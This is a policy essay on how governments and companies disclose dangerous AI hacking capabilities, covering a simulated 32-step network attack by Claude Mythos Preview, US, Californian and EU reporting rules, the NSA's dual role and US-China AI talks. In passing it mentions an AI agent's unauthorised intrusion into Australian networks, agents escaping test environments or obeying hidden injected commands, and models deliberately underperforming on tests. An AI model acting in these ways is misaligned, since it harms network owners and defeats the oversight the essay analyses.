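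The norms have not stopped states from preparing attacks on infrastructure. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in energy, water, transport and communications networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan. If the report is right, China eventually told the United States something about its offensive capabilities in order to deter it, which is also what Segal thought the Americans had been doing in 2014.

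American policy has moved the same way. The White House released a new cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, and its six priorities mostly continue earlier policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy is much more open about attack, however. Bridget Johnson's *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries* reports that it calls the cyber operators and tools used against Iran and Venezuela the best in the world, and endorses offensive operations to defeat hackers before they break into American networks. The government now talks about its capabilities, which Sanger had wanted it to do to deter attacks, but he had also wanted it to discuss giving some of them up.

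The strategy fills only a few pages and does not explain how the tools work. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reports that officials planned to re-examine policies including NSPM-13, the classified memorandum on who may approve an attack. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), the administration will also create incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. A foreign government that finds an American intruder may then have to work out whether a company or the military sent it, and a briefing on Pentagon doctrine would only partly help.

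## What should be disclosed about dangerous AI capabilities

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available. Anthropic, a private company, published a long report on what the model could do, whereas a government that had built such a tool would probably have classified it.

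A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as skill at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack had 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking control of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute published the result the same month.

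Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker who fails can try again, and if the true rate was 30 percent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The institute also cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

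The institute revealed that the capability existed and roughly how strong it was. An attacker learns very little from this about how to attack a network. Anthropic also described some of the flaws Mythos had found in widely used software, after the makers had repaired them. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic commitment, the method that researchers had proposed for a North Korean list of nuclear sites, and promised the details later. This suited Anthropic, which wanted the flaws repaired, but a state that keeps a flaw as a weapon would never want to reveal it.

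Disclosing that a model can attack networks also weakens its owner's offensive capability less than disclosing a zero-day. A single patch can make a zero-day useless, but a model can look for another flaw after one is patched. A developer can therefore disclose a result like the British one without making the model useless, so the dispute is mostly about who should be told, how soon, and in how much detail.

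### Who would hear of it, and when

Suppose a developer discovers, partway through training a new model, that it can finish the same 32-step attack. What happens next depends on the rules:

| Arrangement | Who hears of the result | When | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal clearinghouse, proposed in 2024 | A government coordinator, then the agencies that can respond | During training | Enough evidence to judge the danger |
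| The US order of June 2026 | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | Access to the model itself |
| California's SB 53 | The public | When the developer releases the model | A summary, with some facts removed |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on sale in Europe | A detailed report |

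*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed the clearinghouse, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws privately before publishing them. In its worked example, the coordinator passes the developer's report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and tells the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model, then works with federal agencies to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. A year later, an adversary builds an equally capable model but achieves almost nothing with it.

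That ending is optimistic because many operators are slow to install patches, as WannaCry showed. A year may be enough for web browsers but is probably too short for old hospital equipment or water plant controllers.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to make the reports compulsory. They estimated that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them from five to ten companies. At the time, an executive order by President Joe Biden already required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

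President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), relies on developers to volunteer access to their models. Officials develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in training qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

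Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order does not set how long those partners should have the model before everyone else, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, not dangerous capabilities. Its members would coordinate how flaws are found and fixes are distributed. They would hear about the flaws that a model like Mythos finds, but a report that a new model can complete a network attack would go through the voluntary framework.

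California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to large developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. They may remove trade secrets, or facts that would endanger public safety or national security, if they explain what kind of information they removed and why. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

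The 32-step attack might not appear in either summary. The law treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model could carry it out without meaningful human oversight and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could decide that an attack on one ordinary company did not meet that threshold.

The EU's rules require disclosure earlier, but the first disclosure is less useful. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations in training a model, or of learning that it will pass them. Under a code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have signed, the developer then gives the AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks by the time it puts the model on the European market. European officials would therefore know that a large model was coming before anybody knew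 what it could do, but they might not learn about the network attack until the model's release. If the developer gave the model only to American partners, European officials might not receive the report at all.

California and the EU use computing power as their trigger because developers can measure it in advance. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that computing power is only a screen, because a short round of further training can change what a model can do without using much more of it. The American order avoids this problem by relying on tests of the capability itself. But developers cannot predict whether a model will cross the order's threshold, because the government keeps it secret.

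### The American framework since August

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished, but gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays leaks to the news site Axios, describes the framework itself as classified. It adds that the government hosts the models in secure environments, restricts company employees' use of them during the review, and exempts open-source models.

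If the exemption is real, it leaves a large gap. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Advance warning would matter most for an open model that could complete the 32-step attack, because no later decision could keep it from attackers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview that the big companies received.

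In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether a company took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

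It is also hard to tell how voluntary the process is. According to De Mooy, it ran informally in the two months before the framework was due, and labs probably judged that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. During that period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations have early access to such models, and nobody has published the criteria for joining them.

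The public has lost a source of test results. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and not much more than O'Brien and colleagues expected to spend on receiving and sorting reports alone.

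Private auditors may fill part of the gap. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have an independent board committee review their compliance with a White House accord by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

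The same White House statement shows how little outsiders may learn. It repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks and hospitals rely on cryptography to keep their data secret, but a bank could not tell from that sentence whether it needed to do anything.

### What a published result gives away

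Few people want developers to publish everything. O'Brien and colleagues favour compulsory reports that stay confidential while defenders prepare. The Trump administration prefers voluntary, classified sharing. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but wants the government to publish its criteria and yearly statistics on its reviews. The British institute publishes some results.

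The danger of misuse depends mostly on how much detail is disclosed. A score of three in ten doesn't help a criminal carry out an attack. The instructions and software that guided the model through the attack could be useful to anyone with access to a similar model, and the unrepaired flaws it found would be even more useful. Criminals and spies can still use a bare score to identify which model is worth stealing, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that premature publicity can alert malicious actors to a capability.

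Keeping a dangerous capability secret helps only the defenders who are told about it. The White House order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that may need access to advanced models, but most of them are unlikely to be among the first hundred to get it. They could still act on a public warning, for example by installing patches sooner or disconnecting old machines.

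A review can also use up time that defenders need. If an adversary will build an equally capable model in a year, as in O'Brien and colleagues' example, a 30-day review before any partner gets the model shortens the partners' head start by about 8 percent. If the adversary needs only three months, the review shortens it by a third. The government can use the month to protect its own networks, but the partners run most of the software that attackers would target.

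If AI models like Mythos help developers find and repair flaws faster, an unused zero-day is less likely to last. Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that a state holding one then has more reason to use it soon. Publishing news of a powerful new AI model could therefore push some states to strike early, although the AI model's existence would eventually have the same effect.

Companies worry more about competitors reading their results than about criminals doing so. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers feared leaks from government, which could expose trade secrets or damage their reputations. A test score reveals almost nothing about how a company trained its model, so companies should find compulsory reporting of scores tolerable. Giving officials access to the model is riskier, because a thief who copied its files would have the whole product. But access also provides much better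 evidence, since officials who have only a score must trust whoever ran the test. Companies therefore face the same trade-off between transparency and security as states under arms inspection.

Developers and their employees can face legal risks when they test for dangerous capabilities or report them. If a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person testing it might risk prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act. O'Brien and colleagues also noted that many employees had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no protection if they reported a danger. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the law to protect people and companies that report. SB 53 now gives some protection to whistleblowers at large developers.

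Compulsory reporting also helps honest companies. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that reports a worrying result may lose a month while a competitor that keeps quiet can release its model immediately. If both have to report, neither gains by staying silent, provided the government can catch violations.

### Who can check the result

Secrecy protects the tests. If the NSA published the tasks it uses, developers could train their models on them, and a high score would no longer mean much. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to fail them. This is a reason to hide the tasks, but the government could still publish how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided in each case.

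A government could probably publish its threshold for a dangerous capability while keeping the test for it secret. De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption long gave companies a published threshold, such as a key's length in bits, while officials kept their own assessment methods classified. An AI equivalent might say that a model qualifies if it can take over a simulated company network without human help. Developers would then know roughly whether their models qualified without seeing the test.

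She also wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government can name a legal power to stop the release. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. At present, a developer that disagrees with the NSA may not know the basis for the agency's position.

Publication also helps others notice weak evidence. Anyone who reads the British institute's account can see that the result rests on ten attempts and that the network had no defenders. A minister reading a secret assessment might learn only that a model "can complete a network attack", and not whether it succeeded in three attempts out of ten or all ten. Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues complained that a test designed for one company's model often could not easily be used on another's, so officials may struggle to compare results even when they have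 all of them.

### An agency that tests attack tools and uses them

The NSA is in some ways the obvious agency to judge whether a model is good at hacking, because few other organisations know as much about hacking. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and its director has usually led Cyber Command, the military force that carries out cyberattacks. For up to 30 days, the NSA could have a flaw-finding tool that no outside defender yet had.

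The White House order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but those rules are not public. The order also does not specify what officials should do with a flaw they discover while testing a model. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process may apply, but outsiders could not tell whether it does.

This conflict of interest could distort the NSA's judgment in either direction. If it wanted to keep a model scarce, it could exaggerate the danger and encourage a slow release. If the model could find flaws that the agency was already using, it might prefer that defenders not get the model. It might also be too lenient with companies because it wanted them to keep volunteering. None of this is evidence that the NSA has misjudged any model, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if it had.

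In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models independently, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money and already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

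Her proposal would guard against mistakes and against pressure from developers. It would offer less protection against the NSA's own interest, because the centres she names already work for the agencies that the order puts in charge of testing. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would also designate the assessors. An assessor who answered to Congress or a civilian department would be more independent, but might have less access to what the NSA knows about real attacks.

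O'Brien and colleagues wanted an impartial coordinator and did not include the NSA among the four agencies they listed as possible hosts. Britain separates the jobs somewhat better. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry but works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

The evidence supports requiring developers to report confidentially to a civilian body, which would send attack results to the NSA for advice. The body could publish a score and a short account of the test after partners have had time to respond. This would mean little extra work for developers, since several already publish similar results. The weak point is the civilian body, because the existing one is small, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes.

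### When an agent breaks in

A capability test shows what a model might do. Governments also want to know when a model has done harm, particularly while acting as an agent, that is, carrying out a long task with little supervision. In 2026, OpenAI was late in notifying Australia of an intrusion by one of its agents.

Delay matters because computer owners cannot repair a weakness or save the evidence of an intrusion they do not know about. A government that discovers the intrusion on its own may also blame the wrong party. An American company's AI agent inside a foreign network could look like an American spy, and officials there might respond as if it were one.

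American agencies published guidance on such incidents on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate. Sharing is voluntary, although other laws may require companies to report a cybersecurity incident. De Mooy mentions a bill that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious AI incident.

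The guidance covers significant actions that compromise an operator's controls and that nobody instructed the agent to take. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the guidance treats an agent tricked by a hacker's hidden command as having followed instructions, so the episode would not count mainly as a loss of control. That distinction helps engineers looking for the cause, but the owner of the damaged computer needs a warning in both cases.

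California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it includes a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so an agent could steal files without triggering the duty. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. These reports go to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. None of the rules would have given Australia a right to hear from OpenAI, and a foreign government will usually have to rely on its own laws or the developer's goodwill.

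### What the United States and China have told each other

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the danger of misuse, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology and suspected that the talks were a trap. Their suspicion was understandable, because Washington had been limiting China's access to advanced chips since 2022. A Chinese official who described the risks of his country's models might have revealed how far behind those models were, or given the Americans another reason for restrictions.

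In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to describe any AI system. Agreement was easy because the promise concerned how each country would use its own nuclear weapons, and neither side arranged a way to verify it.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, and the White House said they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Each government would use the channel to alert the other directly to serious incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

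On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the summit in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, which he said was partly meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems.

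It is unclear whether China and the United States shared testing practices in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said they should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed on an action plan for the wider relationship. Neither report mentions one government explaining a test or an incident to the other.

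The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but other reports do not confirm this. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Negotiators would need a specific definition before they could agree on limits.

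A Chinese official who thought in 2024 that safety talks were a way to hold China back would have found little in November to change his mind. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting despite disputes over chips.

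### Whether incidents and test methods are enough

Rivals have agreed to report accidents to each other without disclosing their weapons. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They signed SALT I eight months later. The accident agreement may have improved relations, but the limits in SALT I depended on satellites that could count launchers, and accident reports could not have replaced those satellites.

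An AI incident channel could prevent a similar misunderstanding. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese electricity company's network, a quick call might persuade China that it was not an attack. But China might doubt the explanation, because an American government that had attacked the network would also have reason to blame a runaway agent. The agent's logs could support the claim, but they might also reveal how it broke in.

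Incident reports disclose some capabilities whether or not governments intend it. A state that admits that an agent escaped from its test environment and entered a guarded network has told its rival that the agent is good at both. States will therefore be tempted to report only incidents that the other side would probably discover anyway. Washington also depends on companies for its information, and the October guidance lets them choose whether to provide it.

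Test methods could be more useful in a negotiation because they give both sides a common unit of measurement. Suppose the two governments wanted to stop companies from publishing any model that completed the 32-step attack more than one time in ten. They could agree on the attack, the number of attempts and what counted as finishing. Neither would have to reveal how well its current models performed. SALT II's negotiators also had to agree on definitions before their numerical limits had a clear meaning.

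The number of attempts in each test would matter a great deal. If the limit were a 10 percent success rate, a model whose true rate was 30 percent would pass as safe about 15 percent of the time in a test of ten attempts, but less than 0.1 percent of the time in a test of 50. A government that wanted a loose limit could ask for few attempts and present this as a technical preference.

Sharing a test can also help a rival build the capability it measures. Developers often train models by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding success, so a realistic simulated network with automatic scoring can be used for training as well as testing. Washington could safely describe its procedures, such as how many attempts it allows and how it guards against a model that deliberately underperforms. But both Washington and Beijing would probably keep their best simulations secret.

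Sharing incident reports and test methods is enough for governments to start negotiating, and perhaps enough for promises about conduct, such as warning each other about runaway agents. A limit on what models can do would require more, because each government would need to know what the other's models could do and whether the limit was working. Methods for checking AI agreements without exposing the models are still mostly unbuilt.

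### Companies hold the capability

The governments would also be negotiating over AI models that they mostly do not own. When the Soviet Union signed an agreed count of its missiles, it commanded all of them. The American government needs legal power to require declarations from companies, and according to its own order, the order's framework creates no compulsory licence. Without that power, an American negotiator could not promise that a declaration of the country's most capable models was complete.

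However, a rival can learn a great deal without asking. Anyone in Beijing with an internet connection could read Anthropic's report on Mythos and the results of the British test. Many Chinese companies let people download their models, so a foreign government can run its own tests on them, which arms inspectors have never been able to do with a rival's missiles. In September 2025 CAISSI, under its earlier name, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

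For published models, the two governments could therefore manage something like a closed deal. A rule against releasing models that passed an agreed attack test would be fairly easy to police, because any violation would be public. But detection would come too late to undo the release, since copies would already have spread, whereas satellites could spot an illegal missile silo long before it was finished.

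The most important models may be those that neither side has made public. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and intelligence services may secretly adapt a commercial model for attack. Companies are also selective in what they report about their own models. A company may advertise a frightening result to impress customers or investors, and say nothing about a failure that would embarrass it. The British test of Mythos was valuable partly because Anthropic did not run it.

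Any baseline would also soon be out of date. The American totals in the SALT II data base barely changed in seven months, but a list of the most capable AI models can change several times in a year. A continuous count, like the one in Truman's plan, would depend on updates from the companies, and these would be of little use unless they arrived before a model's release.

Some of the people who would have to supply those facts want governments to act. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to CBS News. Their employers may be less willing to tell a foreign government about an unreleased product, and the US government has its own reasons for not wanting them to.
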